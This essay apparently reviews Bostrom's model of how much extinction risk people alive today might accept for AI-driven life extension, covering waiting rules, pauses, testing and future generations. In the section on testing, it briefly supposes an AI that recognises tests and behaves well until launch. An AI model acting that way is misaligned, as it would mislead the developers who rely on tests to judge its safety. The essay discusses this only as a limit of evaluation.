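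The surgery analogy makes a high risk seem natural partly because the patient has so little to lose. If she has six months left and the operation would give her ten years, it raises her life expectancy at any risk of death below 95%. For someone with 40 years left, an operation that added ten years would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below 20%. So the average person is in a position like the patient's only if the medicine works extraordinarily well.

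### How much a very long life is worth

The 97% figure is based on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. Bostrom also considers people who care less about later years. At a 3% annual discount rate, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as this year, and one a century from now counts about 5% as much.

For someone with a constant yearly death rate m, remaining life is then worth 1/(m + 0.03) years. Without AI, the death rate is 1/40, or 2.5%, so the value is 1/0.055, or 18.2 years. After success, it is 1/0.0307, or 32.6 years. The cutoff is

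1 − 18.2/32.6 = 44%.

At the other two discount rates Bostrom uses, 1.5% and 5%, the same formula gives 61% and 32%.

At a 3% discount rate, even living forever would be worth only 33.3 discounted years, which puts the highest acceptable extinction risk at 45%. Medicine that raised life expectancy to a million years instead of 1,400 would barely change this cutoff, because about 95% of the discounted value of a 1,400-year life expectancy comes from the first century.

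The 44% cutoff is probably too high for a typical adult, because the formula is based on a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. Most people with 40 years left will die in old age, and few will die in the next decade. If a person were certain to live exactly 40 more years, those years would be worth 23.3 discounted years instead of 18.2, and the cutoff would be 28%. The right cutoff for the world as a whole is probably between 28% and 44%, since some people have many years left and others have few.

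It isn't clear that people should discount their own lives this way. Bostrom models the chance of dying separately, so the 3% stands for pure impatience. A 25-year-old who applied it would count a year of life at 71 as worth only a quarter of a year now, and she might well regret that at 71. But someone who rejects discounting gets a cutoff near 97%, unless a very long life loses value for some other reason.

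One possible reason is that extra years matter less to people who already have many. Ten more years could mean more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 than to someone who would otherwise live for 1,390. Bostrom takes a curvature of γ = 0.26 from studies in health economics, which makes the value of a life of x years proportional to x^0.74. A life 35 times as long is then worth about 14 times as much. This lowers the cutoff only to 93%, or to 35% with 3% discounting added. The estimates of γ that Bostrom cites range from about 0.15 to 0.35, which with discounting give cutoffs from 39% down to 32%.

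This γ describes years of life and is far below the 1.5 or 2 that economists often use for consumption. It may be too low for gambles this large. Someone with γ = 0.26 would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death in return for doubling their remaining years. Bostrom thinks few people would accept a 50% chance, and it's hard to believe many would accept 40%. The estimates also come from health economists' studies of ordinary lifespans, so applying them to 1,400 years is an extrapolation.

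Raising γ to 1 or above creates a different problem, because Bostrom's formula then makes immediate death infinitely bad and the cutoff for an immediate launch drops to zero. People don't behave as if this were true, since they accept a small risk of death when they drive. Bostrom also tries an exponential formula, which caps the value of a long life. It gives broadly similar launch dates but usually fits the survey data less well.

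### Is seventy years enough?

Some people think a life of about seventy years is complete. On this view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", dying at 40 is a misfortune but living far beyond seventy adds little. Suppose a 30-year-old can expect to live 37 of the 40 years before she turns seventy, and AI medicine would secure all 40. If later years are worth nothing, the highest extinction risk she could accept for that medicine is 1 − 37/40, or 7.5%.

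The view has this effect only if it is nearly absolute. If each year after seventy counts for a tenth of an earlier one, 1,360 such years are still worth 136 earlier ones. If people would live ten years past seventy without AI, the cutoff is about 78%. Discounting would lower the cutoff, but its effect does not depend on the idea of a complete life.

Bostrom thinks the idea of the "full cup" is attractive mainly because old age now brings illness, loneliness and the loss of friends. A healthy 90-year-old with healthy friends might have as much reason to go on living as anyone else. He cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. Relatives and others who answered for them underestimated how much they wanted to live. Patients still alive a year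 later were even less willing to trade time for health.

The study is good evidence against the claim that life after seventy is worthless. That claim also implies that killing a healthy 75-year-old does her almost no harm, which is reason enough to reject it. The study is weaker evidence about living for centuries, because a patient who badly wants another eleven months may not want another thousand years. The milder claim that life becomes somewhat less valuable after a few centuries is harder to rule out.

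Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's calculation mostly ignores what people actually want. He guesses that the average person, asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, would not say 95%, 20% or even 1%. He has no survey to support this. But if he is right, the cutoff formula implies that such people value the thousand-year life at barely 1% more than the life they have, or that they care about something besides their own years, such as humanity's future. Bostrom could reply that people misjudge their interests. Haggstrom anticipates this reply and considers it unacceptably paternalistic when a mistake could kill everyone.

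### Who gains from an early launch

People with the fewest years left have the least to lose. The cutoffs below come from putting different remaining lifespans into Bostrom's formulas, assuming a life expectancy of 1,400 years after success.

| Years left without AI | All years count equally | 3% discounting | 3% discounting and γ = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 96% | 34% | 27% |
| 40 | 97% | 44% | 35% |
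| 10 | 99% | 76% | 66% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 97% | 93% |

Without discounting, nearly everyone gains from a launch at almost any risk. With discounting, people's interests conflict. For example, a launch with a 50% risk of extinction would be a good bet for someone with ten years left to live but a bad one for someone with 60.

Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than healthy, comfortable people should. The poor have less to lose if their lives are harder now, and they tend to die sooner. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in remaining years is smaller because poor countries have younger populations.

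People also care about each other. An old woman might want to delay advanced AI for her grandson's sake, while he might want to speed it up for hers. Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out.

He then considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Suppose half the population has 60 years left and half has ten. With 3% discounting and equal weights, the cutoff for the whole group is 55%. If the people with ten years left count double, it rises to 62%. So giving priority to the worse off can justify more risk and an earlier launch.

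But it isn't obvious that old people are worse off, since they have already had most of their lives. Bostrom denies that this weakens their claim to more life. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with the same genetic disease. Both will die at 30 unless they receive a drug that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He doesn't think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just because the 10-year-old has lived for less time.

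He finds it more plausible to compare whole lifespans. In rich countries, people now around 80 probably have the shortest expected lifespans, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress. Giving priority to people with short lives therefore still favours an early launch. In poor countries, where more children die young, the effect is unclear. On the full-cup view, this priority favours waiting, because old people have already had their seventy years and an early launch could prevent young people from getting theirs.

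Bostrom applies prioritarianism by ranking people by how their lives would go without AI. It seems at least as natural to give priority to whoever is worst off after the gamble. A child killed at five by a failed launch has had far less life than an 80-year-old who dies of old age in a world without AI, so this version would count against the gamble. Prioritarianism therefore doesn't clearly favour launching early.

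### Whether the medicine would arrive, and for whom

All these cutoffs assume that a successful AI would produce life-extending medicine. In one version of his paper, Bostrom calls it "clear" that developing superintelligence reasonably soon would raise people's life expectancy, and in another he calls it "plausible". "Plausible" fits the evidence better, because the uses of AI that Jones points to, in protein folding, drug discovery and reading medical images, are a long way from giving an 80-year-old the death rate of a 20-year-old. Even so, Haggstrom, who considers Bostrom's conclusions reckless, agrees that the prospects for radical life extension look excellent if superintelligence does what people want.

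The medical gain could also be smaller. Haggstrom notes that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has centred his hopes for AI on a century of scientific progress in a decade. If each decade's worth of that progress added two years of life, people would gain 20 years, as in Bostrom's modest case. The cutoff would then be 33%, or 15% with 3% discounting.

Doubts about the medicine lower the acceptable risk much more when later years are discounted. Suppose a successful AI has only a one-in-ten chance of delivering 1,400 years of life, and otherwise people live as long as they would have anyway. Without discounting, the cutoff is still 77%, because a tenth of 1,400 years is far more than anyone has now. With 3% discounting, it falls from 44% to 7%, so anyone who discounts the future needs to be fairly confident in the medicine before accepting a large risk for it. The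 undiscounted result would justify a large risk for a small chance of a much longer life, which is a reason to be suspicious of it.

The cutoff also depends on how soon treatments arrive. Bostrom argues that AI systems just short of superintelligence probably won't reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach people around the world. Yet his model assumes that mortality drops as soon as superintelligence succeeds. Superintelligence might shorten the research, but unless it could predict the results without trials, it would still have to test treatments on people who age at the usual speed. With 3% discounting, the cutoff would fall from 44% to 31% if treatments took ten years to arrive, and to 21% if they took twenty.

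A delay in the treatment lowers the cutoff most for old people. With a twenty-year wait, the cutoff for someone with ten years left drops from 76% to 19%, close to the 17% for someone with 60 years left. The older person then has little more reason than the younger one to want an early launch, because she will probably die before the treatment arrives. The treatment also has to reverse ageing to help her as much as the model assumes. If it only stopped her from ageing further and left her with a 5% chance of dying each year, she would live another 20 years on average rather than 1,400.

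The models also assume that everyone gets the treatment. Suppose only one person in ten does, and the rest live as long as they would have without AI. Average life expectancy after success would be 176 years, so without discounting, the average would still rise at any extinction risk below 77%. But nine in ten people would face that risk for no extra years. The poor, whom Bostrom counts among those with the most to gain, could easily be in that group, especially if the treatment is expensive.

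Governments could make life-extending treatment available to everyone by paying for it, and they would have good reason to if it also saved them the cost of caring for the old. But people have to bear the extinction risk before they can find out whether governments will pay. Haggstrom thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and people who doubt that the treatment would reach them would have little reason to consent.

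## Whether to wait for safer systems

A risk cutoff compares deploying AI now with never deploying it, but there is usually a third option, which is to deploy it later, after researchers have made it safer. Deploying now can be better than never deploying and still be worse than waiting. In the heart surgery comparison, a patient who would accept a 20% risk of death should still wait a month for a surgeon who loses only 5% of patients, unless she is likely to die first.

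### The waiting rule

Bostrom works out how long people now alive should wait. Suppose a launch today would kill everyone with probability p, and safety research lowers p at a rate r a year. A person's yearly chance of dying is m0 before the launch and m1 after a successful one, so anyone who survives the launch can expect another 1/m1 years. Delaying the launch by a year changes her life expectancy in roughly three ways:

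- She gains r × p × 1/m1 years, because the launch is less likely to kill her.
- She loses m0 × (1 − p) × 1/m1 years, because she might die before the launch.
- She gains the year itself.

The gains equal the loss when

p = (m0 − m1)/(r + m0).

Waiting raises her life expectancy until the risk falls to this level, after which further delay lowers her life expectancy.

If life expectancy is 40 years without superintelligence (m0 = 1/40) and 1,400 years with it (m1 = 1/1,400), and the risk falls at 5% a year, the formula gives a launch threshold of 0.0243/0.075, or about 32%. A risk that starts at 50% takes roughly nine years to fall that far. Launching immediately would give people an average of 700 more years, and waiting nine years would give them about 770. Both are far better than the 40 years expected without superintelligence, so launching at 50% risk easily passes the go/no-go test,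 whose cutoff is 97%. But launching today is the wrong choice, because waiting gives people about 70 more years on average.

Once the benefit is large, making it larger barely changes when to launch. If success stopped people dying altogether, m1 would be zero and the threshold would rise only from 32% to 33%. A larger benefit makes it worse to die while waiting but also worse to die in a failed launch, and the two effects almost cancel. So even an unlimited benefit wouldn't justify launching at a 50% risk while the risk was falling this fast. But if success added only 20 years of life, people should wait until the risk reached 11%, which would take 30 years.

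The rule probably overstates the harm of waiting. It uses a 2.5% annual chance of death for everyone, so one person in five dies during the nine-year delay. In reality, about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, or 170,000 people a day, because most people are far from old age. At that death rate, the threshold is 12%. The rate would rise as the people now alive grew older. If it reached 1.2% in twenty years, the threshold would then be 18%, and a risk that started at 50% would take about twenty years to fall that far, roughly double the wait under the original death rate.

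Launching too late can also be a fairly small mistake. One reader of Bostrom's paper reran the model with a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year. The best wait is eight months, which gives people 1,120 more years on average. Waiting eleven years would give them 1,008, a tenth less, but cut the extinction risk from about 19% to 6%.

### Fast and slow safety progress

The best wait depends heavily on how quickly the risk falls. The waits below are for a starting risk of 50%. Bostrom reports most of them, and his formulas give the rest.

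| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch | Best wait with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | 50% | 142 years |
| 1% | None | 50% | 29 years |
| 5% | 9 years | 32% | 15 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 19% | 11 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 3% | 4 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% | 1.7 years |

When safety research is very fast, it removes most of the danger within a few years, and people have little reason to wait longer. When it is very slow, a year's delay adds hardly any safety, and people go on dying in the meantime. The longest waits therefore occur at intermediate speeds. With no discounting and a starting risk of 50%, the longest wait is just under ten years, which occurs if the risk falls by about 8% a year.

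The last column shows that slow progress in reducing the risk favours an early launch only when the gamble is already worth taking. With 3% discounting, the highest acceptable risk is 44%, so launching at a 50% risk is worse than never launching. If the risk falls by only 0.1% a year, people should wait 142 years, so in practice nobody now alive would see the launch.

Waiting for the best moment can still leave a large risk. In a fuller version of his model, Bostrom keeps the 3% discount rate, assumes life after success is twice as good, and sets the curvature for years of life at γ = 0.26. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best plan is to wait eight years and launch when the risk is 21%.

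### Pausing once the system exists

Safety research will probably advance unevenly. Bostrom expects only moderate progress before anyone can build superintelligence, because researchers can't yet study the system itself. Once it exists, they can examine it, run it under tight restrictions and use it to help with their work, so he expects a burst of progress followed by diminishing returns.

In his main illustration, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system becomes available, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years and 2% a year after that. The risk nearly halves in the first 16 months, so a 50% risk would fall to about 26%. If the system were ready today, the best pause would be about four months for a starting risk of 5%, 16 months for 20% or 50%, and just over six years for 80% or more.

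The pauses are this long because they end exactly when the assumed rate of progress drops. The case for pausing about a year therefore depends on a guess that the fast progress lasts about a year. If researchers took five years to learn what Bostrom expects them to learn in one, the best pause would probably be much longer.

He also considers a planner who can speed up development. Suppose superintelligence is ten years away, the risk is 50%, and safety research lowers it by 5% a year until then. The best plan in his model, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build the system at once, pause for 16 months and launch almost nine years ahead of schedule.

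Rushing to build the system, as that advice recommends, helps only if the developer can then pause, and rushing could easily make pausing harder. In the model, researchers make the same rapid gains however little work they did beforehand, and the planner can reliably stop. In practice, a developer can pause safely only if its rivals are behind or agree to pause too. Bostrom says that any lead is now a small number of months, which is less than the 16 months needed in his own model.

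### Letting tests decide

A fixed date is a poor plan if nobody knows how dangerous the system is. In another version of the model, the system's initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. Developers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the probability that it fails each test equals its current risk.

A single test at the very start would lower developers' estimate of the average risk from 50% to about 20% if the system passed, and raise it to about 80% if it failed. But a system with a 20% risk would still pass four times in five. Bostrom accepts that such tests can identify terrible systems but usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

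The best policy is to launch early if the system repeatedly passes its tests and to keep working if it fails. Compared with launching on a fixed date, testing delays the average launch in some of Bostrom's scenarios and brings it forward in others. In one, the average wait rises from 3.9 to 5.1 years and the risk at launch falls from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, the wait falls from 6.3 to 4.2 years and the risk rises slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. Testing raises expected utility in every scenario, but by less than 4%.

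Better tests could be worth much more than that, but worse ones could do harm. The model assumes that more dangerous systems are more likely to fail tests. If a system recognised a test and behaved well until launch, that assumption would be false, and every pass would make developers more confident without good reason. Tests are also useless if the developer intends to launch regardless of the results.

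### Humanity's survival and delayed growth

Binder's model of state risk and transition risk has almost the same structure as Bostrom's rule but a different goal, which is to make humanity as likely as possible to survive. The cost of waiting is therefore the yearly chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, wipes everyone out. Writing s for that chance, and assuming that a successful system ends all such dangers, people should deploy when the AI risk falls to

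s/(r + s).

If s is 0.1% a year and the AI risk falls at 10% a year, the threshold is about 1%. If the risk falls at 5% a year, as in the earlier example, the threshold is 2%, and with a starting risk of 50% the wait is about 65 years, compared with nine under Bostrom's rule. The results differ because an individual is far more likely to die in a given year than humanity is to go extinct. Which result should set the date depends on how much weight one gives future generations.

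Binder points out that a government or company that cares mainly about its own survival will accept more risk than is good for humanity. By the same formula, a government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would deploy once the risk fell to 9%. If a new safety technique cut the risk from 15% to 5%, that government would deploy, even though humanity should wait for 1%. Sharing safety research could therefore raise the chance of extinction, unless something else holds such a government back.

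Binder's formula also implies that if the background danger never disappears, humanity should eventually deploy the system, however dangerous it remains. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a related case against slowing technology in general, that faster progress means less time at each dangerous level of technology. Their argument applies less well to a pause on the most powerful AI alone, because work on AI safety and pandemic defences could continue.

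*‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024), Tom Houlden's blog post about Jones's paper, adds the option of a pause to Jones's growth model. It assumes that the economy grows at 2% a year without the AI and 30% with it, and that running the AI carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The AI doesn't lengthen anyone's life in this version, so the drawback of a pause is that people get rich later.

Houlden first models a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. When utility has little curvature, the pause can raise the discounted value of the future by up to 3.27%. In most of the other cases it lowers that value, by around 0.4% in the worse ones. He then looks for the best pause length, with the risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. His original results included best pauses of 5 and 13 years, which cut the yearly risk to 0.6% and 0.27%, but in most cases it was best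 not to pause.

In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in these results. His code had picked the best option among similar pause lengths, so it missed some worthwhile pauses of quite different lengths. For example, with γ = 2, a 2% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, his corrected set-up gives a best pause of about 15 years. That pause makes the future only about 1% better than the best plan without a pause, so the model is weak evidence for any particular length. But the original table does not show that pauses are rarely worthwhile.

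### If medicine can treat ageing without superintelligence

The main harm of waiting in Bostrom's model is that people die before the launch, so waiting would do much less harm if doctors could slow ageing without superintelligence. Suppose ordinary medicine raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 100. With the risk falling at 5% a year, the threshold for launching would drop from 32% to 15%, and the best wait from a 50% starting risk would be 23 years instead of nine. If medicine alone gave people 1,400 years, the threshold would be zero. Longer life would then be no reason to accept any risk from superintelligence, though people might still accept some for a better life.

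Bostrom considers this last case in his model with phases, where life after success is also twice as good. For a system that is ready today with a 50% risk, the best pause grows from 16 months to just over six years. With a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%, the best pause is 15 years.

People could have reason to wait even before the treatment existed. Bostrom suggests that if they were confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years. Most of them could expect to live that long, and their risk of dying during the wait would be about the same as it is over ten years now.

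A reader objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely longevity treatments are. Bostrom models safety progress with eight scenarios and several phases, but his main results all assume that mortality stays the same until launch. He works out what a medical breakthrough would change but doesn't give it a probability. He didn't give one in his reply either, but said that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile, that it had been slow so far, and that expensive treatments might not reach most of the world.

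The objection is good, and it matters most for young people, because a 30-year-old might well live to see a breakthrough in the 2050s, while an 80-year-old can't count on it. Bostrom acknowledges that AI systems short of superintelligence might also speed up the research, and people could keep using those systems during a pause on more powerful ones. He sees this as a reason to pause late, once such systems exist. It is also a reason to doubt that each year without superintelligence would lead to as many deaths as he assumes in his main results.

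Mortality could also rise. Bostrom thinks that if the death rate changed suddenly around the arrival of superintelligence, it would more likely rise than fall, because AI might help people make biological weapons or start wars. If the death rate doubled, the best pause for a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe would shrink from 16 months to about seven.

### What could go wrong with a pause

The models assume a planner can start and stop a pause at will. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a real pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. One critic, replying to him online, says many of these describe a pause that fails, which doesn't show that carrying on would be safer. That is true, but anyone proposing a pause still has to consider how likely it is to fail and how much harm a failed one would do.

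The most serious worry about a pause seems to be that development would move elsewhere. If one country stopped, development could continue in secret, in less cooperative countries or in companies that care less about safety. If the pause exempted national security, the work could move to the military, with less public oversight and more interest in weapons. An international agreement would reduce these dangers, but countries might cheat or accuse each other of cheating. On this point, the case for pausing depends on whether compliance can be verified. The critic argues that large data centres are no harder to control than nuclear material or chemical and biological weapons, which governments already restrict.

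Bostrom fears that if hardware and algorithms kept improving during a pause, developers could make a sudden and dangerous leap when it ended, or people might eventually be able to run superintelligence on home computers. The critic replies that a proper pause would stop this progress too. This reply works less well for research than for hardware, because governments could limit chip production but would find it much harder to stop researchers having ideas. The danger from continued progress grows with the length of the pause, so it counts against long pauses more than short ones. Bostrom also fears that society would miss the chance to get used to weaker AI first, but people could still get used to the systems that already exist.

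Some dangers arise if a pause works too well. Governments might build an oppressive system to enforce it, or a temporary ban might become permanent. The critic points out that controls on nuclear material haven't produced a global tyranny, and expects governments to lift the pause once the world agrees that AI is safe or that the risk is worth taking. But that agreement might never come. Bostrom notes that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own reasons to delay. A pause that expired unless governments renewed it would be less likely to last by accident, but it would also be easier to end too soon.

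A pause could also come too early and make people unwilling to pause again. Warnings could lose credibility if nobody heeded them and no disaster followed. The critic thinks a pause in 2023 might have been too early but doubts that one in 2026 would be. Campaigners could reduce the problem by tying a pause to evidence, such as failed safety tests, though they would then have to agree on the tests in advance.

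Bostrom also worries that a pause could cause a recession and make people fight harder over limited resources. The critic answers that the world prospered before advanced AI. That is a fair reply to the claim that the economy needs superintelligence, but a pause could still cause a painful fall in investment. A pause would also prolong the world's exposure to existing dangers that better AI might have reduced. The critic replies that nobody knows how to control such an AI, so it could just as easily add to the dangers.

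The remaining worries are mostly about politics. Lawmakers might pass rules that create paperwork without making AI safer. Campaigners might become extreme, AI companies might unite to play down the risk, and governments might compete harder once they saw how important the technology was. Any serious attempt to regulate AI could have these effects, and the critic says the industry is already pushing back. Bostrom accepts that even a failed campaign might do some good, for example by attracting money to safety research.

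How much these dangers matter depends on who pauses. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new enforcement powers and ends automatically when a rival catches up, but it would be short because leads are currently small. A government moratorium could last longer, but it carries more risk of bad rules, military exemptions and a ban that nobody lifts. A worldwide ban would leave fewer places to develop AI in secret but would be the most likely to become permanent.

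He also describes a more limited agreement, in which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed time and inspectors would check that their biggest AI centres were idle. This could provide the pause of about a year that is best in his model with phases. The agreement would be much harder to sustain for twenty years, the wait calculated from the simple waiting rule with realistic death rates and a 50% starting risk.

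## Future generations, aversion to risk and the badness of extinction

If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, people alive today live longest on average if they wait about nine years before launching superintelligence. Humanity has the best chance of surviving if it waits about 65 years. The answers differ because extinction would kill eight billion people and also prevent all future generations from existing.

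### Counting people who don't exist yet

Unlike an impersonal view, a person-affecting view leaves out future generations. Eight billion people with 40 years left each have roughly 320 billion years of life between them. If AI gave them 1,400 years each, they would have about 11.2 trillion. Counting only these years, as a person-affecting view does, gives the 97% cutoff in Bostrom's simplest model.

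In 2013, Bostrom used a conservative estimate of humanity's future, a billion people at a time for a billion years, which comes to a billion billion years of life. If we included those later generations and AI affected them only by causing extinction, the cutoff would fall to about 0.001%, because the gain to people alive today is tiny compared with what extinction would destroy.

Many people care about future generations, but less than they care about the living. The cutoffs below come from the same arithmetic, with each year of a future person's life counting for only a fraction of a year of a living person's life.

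| Weight on future people | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| 1/100,000 | 51% |
| 1/10,000 | 10% |
| 1/1,000 | 1% |
| Equal to living people | 0.001% |

So even a very slight concern for future people can overturn the 97% result. But the table assumes a very long future. If humanity could expect only another 10,000 years at its present size, the cutoff with equal weights would be 12%.

The impersonal view can also justify large risks. If AI made every later life 10% better, the cutoff would be at least 9%, however many lives there were. If humanity had a 20% chance of dying out soon without AI, and a successful AI would remove that danger, the cutoff would be about 20%. Bostrom expects superintelligence to help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons. The impersonal view does rule out taking a large risk only to benefit people now alive.

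Haggstrom's *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) uses a one-in-a-million risk of extinction to illustrate how much counting future generations matters. The expected toll is 8,000 deaths if only people alive today count, and 10 billion if the ten million billion future lives in Bostrom's estimate are included. But Haggstrom is wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers. Some of Bostrom's larger estimates, which include space colonies and simulated minds, would make even a risk of one in 10^30 look terrible, and the chance that crossing a street sets off a global catastrophe could be higher than that. He now considers future generations an impractical detour when arguing for action on AI, since the technology might kill everyone alive by 2030.

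### From astronomical waste to existing people

Bostrom made the best-known impersonal argument about delay in 2003. He estimated that the local supercluster of galaxies has about ten trillion stars, and that each could support ten billion people. More than ten trillion potential lives are therefore lost for every second of delay in settling them, which he called astronomical waste.

Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology as fast as possible, although this argument seems to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any realistic delay would last years or decades. If the future lasts more than a billion years, one percent of it is more than ten million years, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

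In the example of a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, this reasoning supports waiting about 330 years, until the risk is roughly one in fifty million. This is longer than the 65-year wait because the reasoning leaves out everything else that could wipe out humanity in the meantime.

In the 2003 paper, Bostrom also considered the person-affecting view. He wrote that if nobody alive would live to see the new era, each person would lose about 40 years to extinction, a disaster similar in scale to world poverty or disease. But he thought there was at least a 1% chance that some people would live long enough to benefit enormously. Someone who cared only about existing people would then have to balance safety against speed, because those people could die of old age before the new era arrived.

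Bostrom's 2026 paper develops that part of the earlier argument. The two papers reach very different waiting times, but they don't contradict each other because they address different questions. Bostrom says in his preface to an online version that he originally planned to include the impersonal analysis but set it aside because the text was already too long. He adds that he might never write it.

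Haggstrom finds this unacceptable. He calls the paper's statement of its limits a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom present a case for rushing ahead and then, if challenged, say he was only working out what one ethical view implies. He thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for choosing to publish this analysis first, when a misaligned AI might leave no time for the other one. He also points out that many living people, himself included, care about future generations, and that the paper leaves this preference out.

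Bostrom answered a similar complaint from another reader. He said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. But he said it could be one part of a more plausible view, or one party in a "moral parliament" where several ethical theories have votes, so it is worth knowing what it implies. He accepted that people might quote the paper without its qualifications.

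Working out one view at a time is normal in philosophy, and governments do spend far more on living citizens than on distant generations. Still, the paper encourages some of the misreading. Its abstract says without qualification that developing superintelligence "is not like playing Russian roulette", and the paper says only much later that its analysis implies no particular policy. A moral parliament also wouldn't simply adopt the person-affecting party's launch date. Even with a small share of the votes, the impersonal party would bargain hard for a longer wait, because it would have much more at stake.

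### Why patience can justify more risk

The impersonal argument suggests that people who care more about the future should accept less risk. In Jones's model, this is true when AI only makes people richer, but the reverse is true when it also makes them live longer. The figures below are his cutoffs for an AI that immediately brings infinite consumption, with γ = 2.

| Discounting of the future | No life extension | Death rate halved |
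|---|---|---|
| Jones's usual rate | 7.1% | 30% |
| About 1.5 percentage points lower | 3.1% | 91% |

Without life extension, a more patient society would lose more from extinction. It would also gain less from AI, because ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually make people rich anyway. The cutoff for acceptable risk approaches zero as the discount rate does.

The 91% figure depends on how the population grows. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so if half as many people die each year, the population grows half a percentage point faster forever. After 1,000 years, it is nearly 150 times as large as it would otherwise be. A planner who adds up everyone's well-being and barely discounts the future places enormous value on those extra people. The 91% therefore mostly reflects a bigger population and is a poor measure of how much anyone gains from living to 200.

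Jones doesn't think the assumption is important. He gives another example in which the same number of people are born each year and each lives for a fixed time. Doubling lifespans doubles the population and so doubles total well-being. With no discounting, that justifies a risk of up to 50%.

In this example, as in his result, a more patient planner accepts more risk, but the cutoff stays far below 91%. If the number of births stays constant and AI halves the death rate, the cutoff from longer lives alone is 25% when the planner discounts the future at 1% a year and 50% when she doesn't discount it at all.

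If the size of the population is fixed, perhaps because the Earth can support only so many people, longer lives mean fewer births, and the total number of years lived stays the same. In Jones's formula, the cutoff for a patient society would then return to 3.1%, as if AI hadn't extended life. Someone might still prefer one life of 200 years to two lives of 100, but not because it contains more years of well-being.

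He also compares AI now with no AI ever. If safer AI could deliver the same medicine a century later, a patient planner would lose only a tiny part of a very long future by waiting. So the high cutoffs for patient societies don't conflict with Bostrom's 2003 argument, which is about delay.

### Everyone's risk or most people's certain death

In the person-affecting models, a given chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of that share of people. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill.

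One reader replied by imagining that someone could give 3% of people 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97% immediately. The 240 million survivors would have 336 billion years between them, slightly more than the 320 billion that everyone has now. Under the simple model, this would be worth doing. The reader expected nearly everyone to find the idea horrible.

The reader then argued that Bostrom's gamble is even worse than killing 97% of people for certain. The 3% who survive the killing can have children and rebuild, whereas the gamble has a 97% chance of leaving nobody alive. So anyone who rejects the killing and cares even a little about humanity's future should reject the gamble too.

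Bostrom replied that he never called a 97% risk acceptable, and that his later models include considerations the simple one leaves out. He also gave two reasons why killing people by lottery might be worse than the gamble. Deliberately killing a random group may be morally different from letting technology advance. And although everyone in the lottery has the same chance, the outcomes are extremely unequal, which matters to people who value equal outcomes.

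The reader accepted that the later models lower the number but said the problem remained. In one of Bostrom's examples, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 32%, and few people would agree to kill 32% of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries.

Bostrom's point about deliberate killing is a good one, but the example can be changed to avoid it. Suppose that launching the AI had the unwanted side effect of releasing a disease that was certain to kill 32% of people. Nobody would be choosing victims, yet it is hard to imagine a government approving the launch. The point about equality is weaker, because it implies that extinction is better in one respect, since no survivors would be left to be better off than the dead.

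A better reason to prefer the gamble is that survivors of a mass death would grieve. The reader tried to avoid this by having the lottery select whole groups of families and friends, but the survivors would still live in a shattered society. The certain loss could therefore well be worse for the people now alive, although extinction is clearly worse for humanity's future.

Jones's models have the same symmetry, which he says many people reject. The symmetry is a reasonable way to model someone who thinks only of her own survival, but it isn't evidence that the two outcomes are equally bad.

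### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Expected utility counts a 50% chance of a benefit as exactly half the benefit. The philosopher Lara Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, lets a cautious person count it as less than half. The calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome, then adds the improvement from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. In expected utility, the weight is the probability itself. A cautious person might use its square, so that a 50% chance counts as 25%.

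Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of a birdwatcher named Sheila. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. Every new species gives her the same pleasure, so the gamble has the higher expected utility, 50 compared with 49. If she squares probabilities, the gamble is worth only 25, and she should choose the certain 49.

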